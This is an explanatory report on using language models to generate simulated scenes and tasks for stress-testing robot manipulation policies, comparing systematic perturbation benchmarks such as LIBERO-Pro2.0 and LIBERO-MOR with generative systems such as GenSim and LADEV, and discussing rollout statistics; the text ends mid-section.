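# Using language models to generate scene and task variations that stress-test robot policies

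## Robot policies, simulated scenes and what counts as a useful failure

A robot policy is the software that turns a robot's camera images and joint readings into movements. Many recent policies learn from recorded demonstrations and take instructions in ordinary language, so one policy may have to handle hundreds of household or factory jobs in rooms its developers have never seen. Nobody can test every combination of job and room on a physical robot, so researchers run policies in simulators, which calculate the physics and generate the camera images. Somebody still has to decide what is on the table, how the scene is lit and what the instruction says. Researchers now leave many of these decisions to language models, hoping to find the situations in which a policy fails before customers encounter them.

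### How a simulated test works

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build them by taking a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web, and training it further on robot demonstrations until it can predict the human operator's next movement. π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, is often tested. It takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, and outputs a short subtask such as "pick up the plate", then an action chunk, which is a brief run of movement commands. Its training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in real homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, such as other robots and the web. In homes that were not in the training data, it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes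 at a time.

Suppose we want to test whether such a policy can follow the instruction "put the mug on the plate". We start with a scene made up of a table, a mug, a plate, lighting, a background and cameras. The simulator renders the camera images, the policy returns movement commands, and the simulator computes how they affect the arm and the mug. This loop repeats until the mug is on the plate or time runs out. Each attempt is called a rollout. Code called the success condition decides whether the attempt worked. It can use the exact object positions stored in the simulator, so it doesn't need the images. The scene, instruction and success condition together make up a task.

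*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines a task by a distribution over starting states, μ₀, and a goal function, g, that returns 1 or 0 for any state of the simulator. It builds g from predicates such as Open(X) or On(A, B), so our goal would be On(mug, plate), and the rollout ends once every predicate is true. Goal functions like this check little besides where things end up. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, shows a rollout that counts as a success although the robot also put an orange into the bin without being told to.

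LIBERO, SimplerEnv and Isaac Sim recur in this literature. LIBERO, built by Liu and colleagues, is a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations for each. SimplerEnv, which Li, Hsu and colleagues present in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), imitates two common real robot set-ups so that researchers can test policies trained on real data without the real robot. Isaac Sim is NVIDIA's general-purpose simulator, and RoboLab runs on top of it. According to *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026), it combines detailed physics, photorealistic rendering and 3D asset management.

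A variation is a changed copy of a test, made to see whether the policy still succeeds. Even the mug and the plate leave a good deal to change:

- object positions: the mug stands 20 cm further left, or close to the table's edge;
- distractors, meaning objects that the task does not involve: a fork, a bowl, a second mug of another colour;
- lighting: a dim room, or a side lamp that throws the arm's shadow across the plate;
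- camera pose: the camera on the robot's wrist sits a little crooked;
- object shape: a tall travel mug, or an espresso cup with no handle;
- wording: "the cup goes on the dish";
- the task itself: "put the mug upside down on the plate", which also needs a new success condition.

Some of these changes hurt performance more than others. On two easy tasks with a banana and a bowl, Yang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 90 to 100% of rollouts under every lighting change tested, but in only 60% when they displaced the wrist camera. Across all 120 RoboLab tasks, vaguer wording lowered the same policy's success rate from 28.0% to 15.3%. Testing only lighting changes would have made the policy look robust.

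### Why neither real robots nor a fixed benchmark will do

Testing robot policies in the real world takes a lot of people's time. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which a person sets up a scene, types an instruction, runs two policies without knowing which is which, puts the objects back as closely as possible between runs, and scores both. Seven universities ran a total of 612 of these paired tests. To check the resulting ranking, the team also ran every policy on every tested task, and it called the total of 4,284 rollouts the most comprehensive evaluation of generalist policies to date. For comparison, the developers of a simulated benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), ran and reviewed 19,776 rollouts only to check that their tests were sound.

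Real tests are also hard to repeat. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts. After the lab was reorganised, the same policy succeeded in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions. They suspect that the test conditions had shifted, which they could detect because they had kept the starting positions the same. Automation helps a little. *AutoEval* (2025) describes robot stations that test policies around the clock with minimal human involvement, and their results closely match those of human-run tests. However, the two stations open to outside users cover the standard tasks of one dataset.

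So people turn to simulation, usually to a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks, which makes results comparable. But the scores eventually level off. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran six recent models on LIBERO and got average success rates between 96.52% and 98.10%. This is partly because of how people use the benchmark. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) points out that they commonly fine-tune a model on LIBERO's own demonstrations and then test it on the same tasks from a fixed set of starting states, so it is unclear how much of the score a model could earn by retrieving the nearest demonstration.

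*LIBERO-Pro2.0* gives some reason to worry about this. It tested high-scoring policies on the task of putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket, but with the can removed, and the policies still executed the original grasp. When the instruction was replaced with meaningless tokens, the arm followed almost the same path. The paper cautions that this does not prove memorisation, which seems right, since a policy might ignore its instruction for other reasons. But a score of 97% does not mean that the policy has located the soup and acted on the request.

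π0.5's success rate depends heavily on which situations the testers choose. It scores 93.3% on the unmodified LIBERO tasks that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* uses for evaluation, 66.7% on average when the developers alter those tasks before the rollout starts, and 28.0% on RoboLab, whose tasks do not come from the policy's training data. The LIBERO and RoboLab figures come from differently fine-tuned versions of π0.5, so the comparison is rough. Each figure is a success rate on one set of situations, so none is the policy's "real" success rate.

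### What ten rollouts can show

Neither the policy nor the simulator is perfectly repeatable, so the same mug in the same place may end up on the plate in one rollout and on the floor in the next. Each scene therefore has a success probability p, which a tester estimates by counting successes in n rollouts. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side of the estimate. For p = 0.5, that is about 31 percentage points each way with 10 rollouts and about 10 points with 100. Halving the interval takes four times as many rollouts.

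That formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, so researchers tend to use the Wilson interval, which stays within those bounds. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the Wilson interval for ten trials, and the column for a hundred trials is calculated with the same Wilson formula.

| Observed success rate | 95% interval, 10 rollouts | 95% interval, 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–28% | 0–4% |
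| 50% | 24–76% | 40–60% |
| 80% | 49–94% | 71–87% |
| 90% | 60–98% | 83–94% |
| 100% | 72–100% | 96–100% |

Ten rollouts per task is nevertheless common. *HAF-VLA* (October 2026), a paper on humanoid robots, uses ten real rollouts per method and task, and states that its intervals are too wide to establish differences between methods. Yang and colleagues also run ten per task, but they treat the result for any single task as a coarse indicator and recommend at least 100 rollouts for conclusions about one task. Their averages over all 120 tasks are much more precise because they use 1,200 rollouts.

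A search for failures is supposed to find scenes that break the policy, but we learn almost nothing about a scene from one failed rollout. After that failure, the 95% Wilson interval for the policy's success rate runs from 0 to 79%. Suppose the policy put the mug on the plate in 9 of 10 rollouts in the original scene and in 5 of 10 after we moved the lamp. The drop looks large, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.14, which most people would not accept as evidence that the lamp had any effect.

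False failures become a bigger problem when a method tests many scenes. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time in every scene, and is tested on 100 variations with ten rollouts each, each variation has a 3.3% chance of showing five or fewer successes. About three of the 100 will therefore seem to have cut the success rate to 50% or less, though none affects the policy. A method that generates thousands of variations and reports the worst will almost always find apparent failures this way. Rerunning the scenes that look bad with fresh random seeds, and discarding the first results, removes most of these false failures and takes few extra rollouts. In this example, each flagged scene has about a 0.3% chance of again succeeding in no more than half of 20 new rollouts. When a paper reports many failures, it is worth checking whether they were retested this way.

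In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute compared policies over 50 real and usually 200 simulated rollouts per task and condition. The team cautions that overlapping intervals for two success rates do not show that the rates are the same, because a direct test may still detect a difference.

### Failures that matter

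A drop in success that persists when the test is rerun is a real property of the policy in that simulated scene. But the failure matters only if the test is valid, the policy itself is at fault, the situation could occur in use, and the failure has bad consequences. Failures that meet only three of these conditions are easy to find.

A test is valid if it runs, is physically possible and checks whether the robot did what it was instructed to do. The TRI LBM Team tested policies on turning a mug right side up and was surprised that every policy did better on the real robot than in simulation. They hypothesize that the simulator cut rollouts off too early, whereas a person decided when to stop the real robot. When they applied the simulator's time limit to recordings of the real rollouts, the real success rate was similarly low. If they are right, the robot would have turned the mug over in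 many of the simulated "failures" if it had been given more time.

The simulator can also cause failures in a sensible test. Li and colleagues stress that the same commands can move a simulated arm and a real one along different paths if the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints are wrong. In our example, the gripper would close a centimetre beside the mug's handle, even though the policy's commands would have worked on the real robot. Li and colleagues address this by replaying recorded real movements in the simulator and adjusting the simulated joints until the paths match.

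The most debatable condition is that the scene could occur in real use. Suppose the mug and the plate are under a flickering green spotlight, on a table tiled with photographs of other mugs. The physics is sound and the task is clear, so if the policy moves at random, the policy is at fault. But no kitchen looks like this, and a developer with a week to spare would do better to work on something else. Less extreme cases are harder to judge, because homes contain plenty of things that a test designer would have dismissed as implausible.

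How serious a failure is depends on where the robot works, which the simulator doesn't model. In another of the TRI LBM Team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, one policy never left its starting position in 89 of 200 rollouts. In a home, someone standing by would only have to repeat the instruction, whereas a robot that drops a mug over the edge of the table breaks it and perhaps scalds someone's foot. On an unattended night shift, standing still might be the more serious failure. The success rate scores both as 0.

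Large language models can write test scenes faster than any team of people. This report calls the language model, together with its prompt and tools, the generator. Its speed is useful only if the scenes reach the failures just described. A generator could produce ten thousand variations of the mug and the plate, nearly all of them tidy breakfast tables with the mug in easy reach. The question is whether generated variations reach the failures that matter or cluster around the situations most common in text and pictures.

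Researchers disagree about how to find useful failures. Some think people should choose what varies and sweep it systematically, as *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does, so that testers can trace a drop in success to a known cause. Others want language models to write the scenes and tasks, as RoboLab's pipeline can, because people cannot write enough of them. A third group would have the model write a program that defines a distribution of scenes, so that testers can sample as many as they want. Still others think the generator should rewrite instructions or alter scenes and objects in response to the policy's earlier failures.

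## The case for variations chosen by people and swept systematically

On this view, people who know the robot should list what can change in a scene, and a program should work through the list value by value. For the mug and the plate, the list might include how far the mug has moved, how bright the lamp is and how crooked the wrist camera is. Robotics researchers had this idea before VLAs existed and first used it for training.

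### Randomizing scenes for training

Training in simulation is inexpensive, but a network trained on only one simulated table tends to fail on a real one. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues addressed this by varying the simulated images widely. They chose which settings could vary and the range for each, including the textures of the table and objects, the number and position of the lights, the camera's position, and the number of distractors. For every training image, a program drew a new value for each setting from its range. They reasoned that a network trained on thousands of varied tables might also work on a real one. Although trained only on simulated images, their network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough for a robot arm to grasp them.

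This is domain randomization, and its weak point is the choice of ranges. If they are too narrow, the real table falls outside them. If they are too wide, many of the training scenes are too hard to learn from. OpenAI (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice. Suppose a setting such as the size of the cube can vary between a and b:

1. Training starts with a equal to b, so the policy sees one fixed simulator.
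2. Now and then the program pins the setting to one end of its range, say b, draws the other settings at random as usual, and records how well the policy does.
3. After enough of these attempts it averages the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, b moves outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, b moves back in.

The ranges widen only as fast as the policy learns. A robot hand trained this way solved a real cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26.

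*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to choose the ranges over which physical settings vary in training. The model first writes a reward function, the code that scores the robot's behaviour during training, and a first policy learns from it. A program then changes one physical setting at a time, such as friction, and records the values at which this policy still works. The language model receives these intervals and proposes training ranges based on them. A four-legged robot trained this way learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball. But people still decided which settings could vary, and the model only chose among them and set their ranges.

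All three projects varied their simulations to train a neural network. Nobody needed to know which simulated scene the network had failed in, and an occasional absurd scene wasted only a little computing time. Testers, however, need to know which change caused a failure, so they usually replace random draws with fixed values and change one setting at a time. DrEureka's middle step is already a small test of this kind.

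### The same idea as a test

Several teams have applied this approach to LIBERO, where policies score so high on the original tasks that the scores no longer distinguish them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models with more than 90% success on the standard tasks could fall to 0%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) varied seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting state, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and sensor noise. Modest changes to the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting state cut success rates from 95% to below 30%.

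*LIBERO-Pro2.0* has a much longer list, with 42 kinds of change. Twenty-two are made before the rollout starts, such as a taller plate, a lookalike object next to the target, or a crooked camera. The other 20 happen while the robot is working, such as the plate moving after the robot has picked up the object, a camera cutting out for a moment, or the gripper failing to close on its first try. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* evaluates 17 policies on eight held-out LIBERO tasks. The policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of rollouts on the unmodified tasks, 33.9% to 71.2% with changes made beforehand, and 35.3% to 81.8% with changes made during the rollout.

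The timing of a change can matter as much as the change itself. When the developers moved or turned the target object before the start, π0.5 succeeded in 73.3% of rollouts, averaged over the four task groups. When they did so as the arm approached, it succeeded in 50.4%. Camera changes can do less harm when they come later. LingBot-VA, a policy that also predicts how the scene will change, succeeded in 6.3% of rollouts with a camera displaced from the start, and in 60.8% when the camera moved partway through.

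*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups its 22 perturbations by where they enter the robot's control loop. Ten affect the camera images, four the instruction, three the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, three the movement commands, and two the scene itself. Each comes in three strengths with published values, so anyone can reproduce them. The table gives some of the results for π0.5, which succeeded in 97.0% of rollouts without any perturbation.

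| Perturbation (mild / medium / strong) | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (quality 90 / 50 / 20) | 74.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Brighter or darker light (three steps) | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Motion blur (5 / 9 / 15 pixels) | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Part of the image hidden (10 / 20 / 40%) | 62.0% | 45.0% | 21.5% |
| Camera displaced (up to 5° and 1 cm / 10° and 3 cm / 15° and 5 cm) | 68.5% | 46.0% | 31.5% |
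| Commands delayed (1 / 3 / 5 steps) | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| Instruction reworded (20 / 50 / 85% chance of replacing words with synonyms) | 71.0% | 70.5% | 68.5% |
| Distractors added (1 / 3 / 5 objects) | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

Averaged over all 22 perturbations and three strengths, π0.5 succeeded in 62.7% of rollouts, the highest rate of the seven policies tested, and UniVLA had the lowest rate at 39.7%. Hiding part of the image reduced success the most, to an average of 32.7% of the policies' normal rate.

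These sweeps take a lot of computing. Chen and colleagues ran 40 tasks with 22 perturbations at three strengths and five random seeds, or 13,200 rollouts per policy. That is about three times the 4,284 real-world rollouts that the RoboArena team collected across all its policies. Including unperturbed rollouts, Chen and colleagues ran 93,800 for seven policies. But the number of rollouts grows predictably, because each new perturbation adds 600 per policy.

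RoboLab, whose scenes a language model can also write, includes a smaller sweep outside the LIBERO family. Yang and colleagues changed the lighting, backgrounds, object positions and cameras in the two easy banana-and-bowl tasks mentioned earlier. They ran π0.5 and two earlier models from Physical Intelligence, π0-FAST and π0. All three had learned from real robot data, not from simulated demonstrations. These are the success rates in their table:

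| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light colour | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Shadows | 100.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Dim light | 90.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Overexposure | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Background | 85.0% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Table texture | 87.5% | 60.0% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved within 10 cm | 95.0% | 55.0% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved within 20 cm | 95.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Objects moved within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35.0% | 17.5% |
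| External camera moved | 85.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The paper's text claims more robustness than its table supports. It describes the models as robust to lighting, with 90 to 100% success, but only π0.5 performed that well. π0-FAST fell to 70% in dim light, and π0 ranged from 0 to 70%. The text also reports that new backgrounds and table textures reduced success by less than 5%. The table lists π0.5 at 85.0% and 87.5% for these changes but has no row for the unmodified scene, so readers cannot calculate the drop. The finding about the cameras is better supported, because moving the wrist camera hurt all three policies' performance more than moving the external one.

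Yang and colleagues also displaced the cameras and objects at random, recorded which rollouts succeeded, and trained a neural network to estimate how likely each displacement θ is, given a success. Because they gave every displacement the same prior probability, p(θ | success) is proportional to p(success | θ) by Bayes' rule. For the wrist camera, the estimate peaks sharply near zero, so most successes came when that camera had barely moved. For object positions, it peaks about half a metre from the robot's base, which the researchers attribute to the arm's reach. This kind of analysis shows a tester how far a camera or object can move before the policy starts to fail, which a single success rate does not.

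### Comparable scores and traceable drops

The strongest argument for a fixed list is that every policy faces the same tests. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policy FastWAM beats π0.5 on the unmodified tasks, 97.8% to 93.3%, but loses to it, 70.1% to 73.8%, when things change during the rollout. If each policy had faced its own set of scenes, nobody could tell whether that reversal came from the policies or from the scenes. Developers of new policies now use fixed benchmarks in the same way. For example, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested their policy on both LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO in *Leap-VLA*.

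The rankings also seem to hold up fairly well when the list of perturbations changes. The four policies tested in both LIBERO-MOR and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* are π0.5, GR00T N1.7, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA. They finish in that order in LIBERO-MOR, and again under the changes that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* makes before the rollout, but GR00T N1.7 and OpenVLA-OFT score almost the same under its changes during the rollout. Nearly half of LIBERO-MOR's perturbations affect the camera images, so these dominate its average, but its seven policies keep their order if each of the five groups of perturbations counts equally.

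Systematic sweeps also help identify why a policy fails. Chen and colleagues compare each perturbed rollout with an unperturbed one that has the same task, seed and starting state, so that only one thing should differ. The benefit is clearest when they add irrelevant clauses to the instructions. One extra clause cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 92.5% to 0.5% and AVA-VLA's from 95.0% to 1.5%, while the other five policies kept 60% or more of their normal success rate. A developer of OpenVLA-OFT now knows to look at how the model handles instructions, which would be much harder to tell from a failure in a scene where the table, lighting and instruction had all changed.

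Knowing the cause of a failure also helps in fixing it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations with five kinds of change, ten per task, along with ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. On tasks left out of the fine-tuning, success with an obstacle in the arm's path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With displaced cameras, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, so collecting a few more demonstrations probably won't fix the camera problem.

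Both benchmarks also help keep their tests valid by reusing LIBERO's original goals and success conditions, so nobody has to write new code to decide whether a changed task was done. But a changed task can still be flawed. One of LIBERO-MOR's perturbations deletes descriptive words from the instruction without changing the success condition. Some LIBERO instructions specify the black bowl next to the ramekin when a second, identical bowl is on the table. Without "next to the ramekin", even a perfect policy would have to guess which bowl was meant.

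Tracing a drop to one factor also requires the unperturbed and perturbed rollouts to be otherwise identical, and the LIBERO-MOR results give some reason to doubt that they were. JPEG compression at quality 90 is barely visible, yet π0.5 lost 22.5 percentage points under it and GR00T N1.7 lost 33.5. At their mildest, 11 of the 22 perturbations left π0.5 between 72% and 76%, although they have little in common. More strangely, π0.5 did better as distractors were added, reaching 93.0% with five.

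The policies may really be that fragile, but a more likely explanation is that something besides the perturbation differed between the perturbed and unperturbed rollouts. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 scored 93.3% with and without a reworded instruction, whereas in LIBERO-MOR even the mildest rewording lowered its success rate by 26 points. The two teams used different wordings, tasks and versions of the policy, which could account for some of this. Chen and colleagues suggest chance or lucky side effects as reasons why success sometimes rises with severity, but neither would explain a loss that so many unrelated perturbations share. They could check for a difference between the rollouts by running the perturbation code with its strength set to zero. Until someone does, the declines from mild to strong are more trustworthy than the total drops. π0.5's success rate fell from 65.0% to 0.5% as motion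 blur went from mild to strong, and a fixed difference between the two kinds of rollout would not produce that.

### Failures outside the list

The obvious objection is that a sweep finds failures only along the factors that someone thought to list. In a kitchen, the mug may be half full of coffee or hanging from a hook, or a child's hand may be on the table, and neither list includes any of these.

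There is some evidence that robustness to one list of variations doesn't carry over to another. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one fine-tuned partly on LIBERO-Plus data and one trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. The first scored 59.2% and the second 59.3% when changes were made before the rollout, and they scored 63.8% and 64.3% when changes were made during it. Training on LIBERO-Plus variations therefore brought no gain on LIBERO-Pro2.0, even though both benchmarks vary cameras, lighting, object positions and wording. A policy could do well on a published list by training for it, as policies already do on LIBERO.

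Combinations are a bigger problem, because real scenes rarely differ from the training data in only one way. A dim kitchen may also have a cluttered table and a user who words the request oddly. Chen and colleagues change one thing at a time and leave combinations to later work. Their 22 perturbations form 231 pairs. With three strengths per perturbation, running every pair at every mix of strengths on their 40 tasks and five seeds would take 415,800 rollouts per policy. Allowing any number of perturbations at once gives about 17.6 trillion combinations for each task. Combinatorial testing, which packs many pairs into each scene, needs far fewer rollouts to cover every pair, but it makes it harder to trace a failure to one cause.

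*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies on ten pairs and ten triples of changes, a small sample of the 861 pairs and 11,480 triples that its 42 kinds of change allow. All five policies still succeeded in at least 75% of rollouts when an object was recoloured, the table's texture was changed and the lighting was altered partway through. Other results were much worse. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 87.5% of rollouts when the fit between an object and its container was changed, and in 99.2% when an object was recoloured, but in only 12.9% with both changes. If the two changes had acted independently, it should have succeeded in roughly 87%.

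The developers conclude that robustness to single changes doesn't reliably add up to robustness to several, and they may well be right. But this result may come from the test rather than the policies. All five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9%, and the same happened in the two other combinations that included the changed fit. The benchmark has eight evaluation tasks, so a policy that always succeeds at one and always fails at the other seven scores 12.5%. Such similar scores from five quite different policies raise the question of whether the other seven tasks were still possible. The developers checked 1,648 tests by hand, but these were single changes, so the checks don't answer that question for combinations.

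In a less suspicious case, π0.5 recovered in 65.3% of rollouts when the simulator put the object the robot was carrying back down within reach, and succeeded in 94.2% when the instruction changed partway through to an equivalent wording. When both happened, it succeeded in 17.5%. One could not have predicted this from single-factor sweeps, and one would expect a robot in a home to drop a mug and then be told "no, the mug goes on the plate".

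Defenders of the sweep can reply that the list of variations can grow, and so far it has. LIBERO-PRO had four broad factors and LIBERO-Plus had seven. Within about a year, LIBERO-Pro2.0 had 42 kinds of change, including changes during the rollout, which the earlier benchmarks mostly lacked. When a robot fails in a new way, someone can add that failure to the list and test every later policy on it. Aviation and car safety work somewhat like this, since accident investigations lead to new tests.

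This is a good reply where failures do little harm and somebody reports them. It is weaker before deployment, when nobody has seen the failure yet and the list contains only what its writers could imagine. Adding factors also does little to cover combinations, since doubling the number of factors roughly quadruples the number of pairs. As long as benchmarks like these two keep the original goals, no new factor will produce a new task, such as putting the mug upside down on the plate. People can write new tasks by hand, as they did for all 120 in RoboLab's benchmark, but each one takes somebody's time.

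## The case for language models that write scenes and tasks

Language models are trained on text that describes thousands of kitchens, desks and workshops, and on a great deal of simulator code. Supporters of this approach want to use both to test robot policies. Given the theme "breakfast table", a model can propose a scene with a bowl of fruit, a mug and a plate. It can then suggest a task that a parameter sweep would not add, such as "put the mug upside down on the plate", and write the code that checks whether the robot did it.

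Writing tasks by hand takes a lot of work. *SR-Platform* (2026), which describes a system that turns plain-English descriptions of a workspace into simulated scenes, lists what an engineer otherwise has to do: find or make the 3D models, convert them to a format the simulator accepts, write the scene file, position the objects without collisions, and add the robot in a suitable starting pose. The engineer must also write the instruction and the success condition. This work helps explain why hand-written benchmarks usually have only tens to hundreds of tasks, a range given in *GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023).

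Small benchmarks also become less useful as policies improve. π0.5 did badly on RoboLab's 120 hand-written tasks, but *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that a newer policy, AMP1, is already close to saturating them, and attributes most of its remaining failures to flaws in the benchmark. This is the developers' own assessment, but if it is right, the tasks could reveal little more about the best policy within a year of their publication. RoboLab's generator has already written 812 more tasks.

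### From a proposal to a runnable test

Most of these systems go through roughly the same steps:

1. Proposal: the language model suggests a scene, a task or both, usually from a theme or a list of earlier tasks. For us, that might be a breakfast table and "put the mug on the plate".
2. Objects: it picks 3D models from a library, or another model generates them from a text description.
3. Layout: it writes coordinates, or it writes relations such as "the spoon is next to the bowl" and a separate program works out the coordinates.
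4. Success condition: it writes this code too, often by combining ready-made predicates.
5. Checks: programs test whether the code runs, whether objects overlap and whether anything falls over. Some systems also have a scripted robot attempt the task, or ask a second language model for its verdict.
6. Repair: the error messages go back to the language model, which tries again until the checks pass or it runs out of attempts.

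Systems differ in how much of this they leave to the language model. At one extreme, the model writes simulator code freely. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) tested this approach with a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code, which built navigation environments in the game engine Unreal. On its own, the agent scored 0.16 out of 1 for scene quality on nine held-out scenes. Purpose-built tools for placing and moving objects raised the score to 0.45, and checks followed by repair added another 0.10. Nine scenes is a small sample, but the gains are large and suggest that much of a generator's reliability comes from the ordinary software around the language model.

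Results also depend on the language model. In tests by the platform's developers, scenes generated from text alone scored an average of 0.36 with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and 0.77 with Claude Opus 4.6. Supporters can therefore expect their generators to improve as better language models come out, which isn't true of a hand-written list.

### GenSim, RoboGen and GenSim2

The early systems generated tasks for training policies, not for testing them. GenSim extends Ravens, a benchmark in which a robot arm picks, places and pushes objects on a table. Each GenSim task is a program that places the objects afresh every time it runs, then sets the target and instruction for each movement.

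In GenSim, GPT-4 first writes a task description with a name, a list of objects and a summary, and then writes the code. It works from a task library that began with ten human-written tasks. The prompt lists past descriptions, and the model picks a few past tasks whose code it can use as a guide. GenSim then checks whether the new code has valid syntax, whether it runs, and whether a scripted robot can complete the task to produce demonstrations. Finally, a language model acting as critic decides whether the task joins the library. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that the critic has to agree over three votes.

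GenSim has two modes. In goal-directed mode, users name a target task, and the model writes it along with related tasks that lead up to it. In exploratory mode, the model is prompted only to write a task sufficiently different from those already in the library. This mode produced 120 tasks, many of which recombine older ones. For example, "color-ordered-insertion" combines a task about inserting a block into a fixture with one about putting a block in a coloured bowl.

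The generated tasks helped with training. Wang and colleagues pretrained a policy on 70 of them, adapted it with a small amount of real data, and ran it on 12 real tasks with ten attempts each. It succeeded in 62.5% of attempts, which they describe as over 20% better than pretraining on the hand-written tasks alone.

RoboGen, from the same year, starts with a task proposal and a scene, breaks the task into parts, chooses a learning method and writes reward code. A policy then learns the task by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by the reward, so RoboGen doesn't need a scripted robot. This let it include walking robots and soft objects, for which scripted pick-and-place movements are of little use. In *GenSim2*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare their system with RoboGen and argue that RoboGen's approach is more fragile because everything depends on one generated reward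 function.

GenSim2 itself extends GenSim to articulated objects, such as boxes with hinged lids. For the task of opening a box, it works like this:

1. GPT-4 picks the box from a fixed library and writes the task code.
2. The system runs the code, takes a picture of the scene and marks key points on the box.
3. GPT-4V, a version of the model that accepts images, uses the picture and the key points to write constraints on where the gripper has to be.
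4. A motion planner turns these constraints into a gripper pose, and the system shows the pose to GPT-4V.
5. GPT-4V adds the movements before and after that pose.

GenSim2 uses a language model to create longer tasks, such as opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing it. The model can either propose the whole task and split it into parts, or chain together short tasks that already work. Chaining worked better because the other method has to generate every part from scratch. The system generated more than 100 tasks, 50 of them long. Adding its data to a limited set of real demonstrations improved a policy's performance on real tasks by 20%.

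Later systems have continued in this direction. In *AnyTask* (2025), foundation models design manipulation tasks, and three agents try to solve them using motion planning, reinforcement learning or both. Policies trained on the resulting demonstrations run on a physical robot without real training data. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a VLA trained partly on data from RoboInf, which builds scenes, proposes suitable tasks, writes executable success checks and keeps the successful rollouts. In *DemoFoundry* (2026), an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rebuilds a scene from a reference image and writes a program that performs the task. The program looks up the objects' positions when it runs, so it still works after they move and can produce many demonstrations.

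### Why a good training task can make a poor test

A generator built for training can discard any task that its scripted robot, planner or learning method fails to solve, because a task without demonstrations is no use for training. But some of those tasks may have been possible and merely too hard for the solver, and a tester would most like to keep those. If the solver can't handle a mug lying on its side, the finished collection may contain no such mugs. A task that passes this filter does come with a demonstration that it can be done, which is useful in a test.

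Mistakes also matter more in testing than in training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GenSim's three measures of task quality don't detect a mismatch between the instruction and what the task rewards. One such mismatch among 100 training tasks adds a little noise, but in a test suite it causes a policy that followed the instruction to fail.

Training and testing also call for different amounts of similarity and difficulty. GenSim's goal-directed mode writes tasks related to the target task because practising on them helps, whereas a test of generalisation needs tasks unlike those in the training data. SimWorld Studio lowers the difficulty where its navigating agent stalls, which makes sense for a curriculum, but a tester would want to generate more scenes at that point.

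### LADEV: from a description to a test

*LADEV* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these systems built for testing VLAs. It builds on SimplerEnv, in which users have to edit scenes by hand. LADEV's users instead write a short description that gives the number of objects and, if they wish, which objects to include, where to put them, how bright the light is and where the camera stands. GPT-4o translates the description into a list of operations for the simulator to carry out, one for each object and others for the light and the camera. The system has 83 objects to choose from, 18 from SimplerEnv and 65 from the YCB set, a standard collection of household objects. Anything the user leaves out is chosen at random or set to a default value.

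GPT-4o also rewords the instruction. "Pick up apple" might become "grasp apple" or "can you lift the apple". A second model compares the meaning of each version with the original and rejects those that differ too much. In batch mode, one command makes GPT-4o write n scene descriptions and n instructions, each with k rewordings, for n × k instructions in total.

The team ran seven VLAs on more than 4,000 generated scenes. RT-1-400k, a version of an early robot model, was the best at picking up objects, succeeding in 36% of scenes with basic instructions, familiar objects and default conditions. Its success rate fell to 22% with reworded instructions, 20% with changed lighting, 30% with shifted cameras, and 5% with YCB objects, which it had probably not seen in training. The drop for rewording is only just larger than chance would produce in 100 scenes, but two other RT-1 models had similar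 drops. The drop for unfamiliar objects is too large to be chance, though some YCB objects may be harder to grasp.

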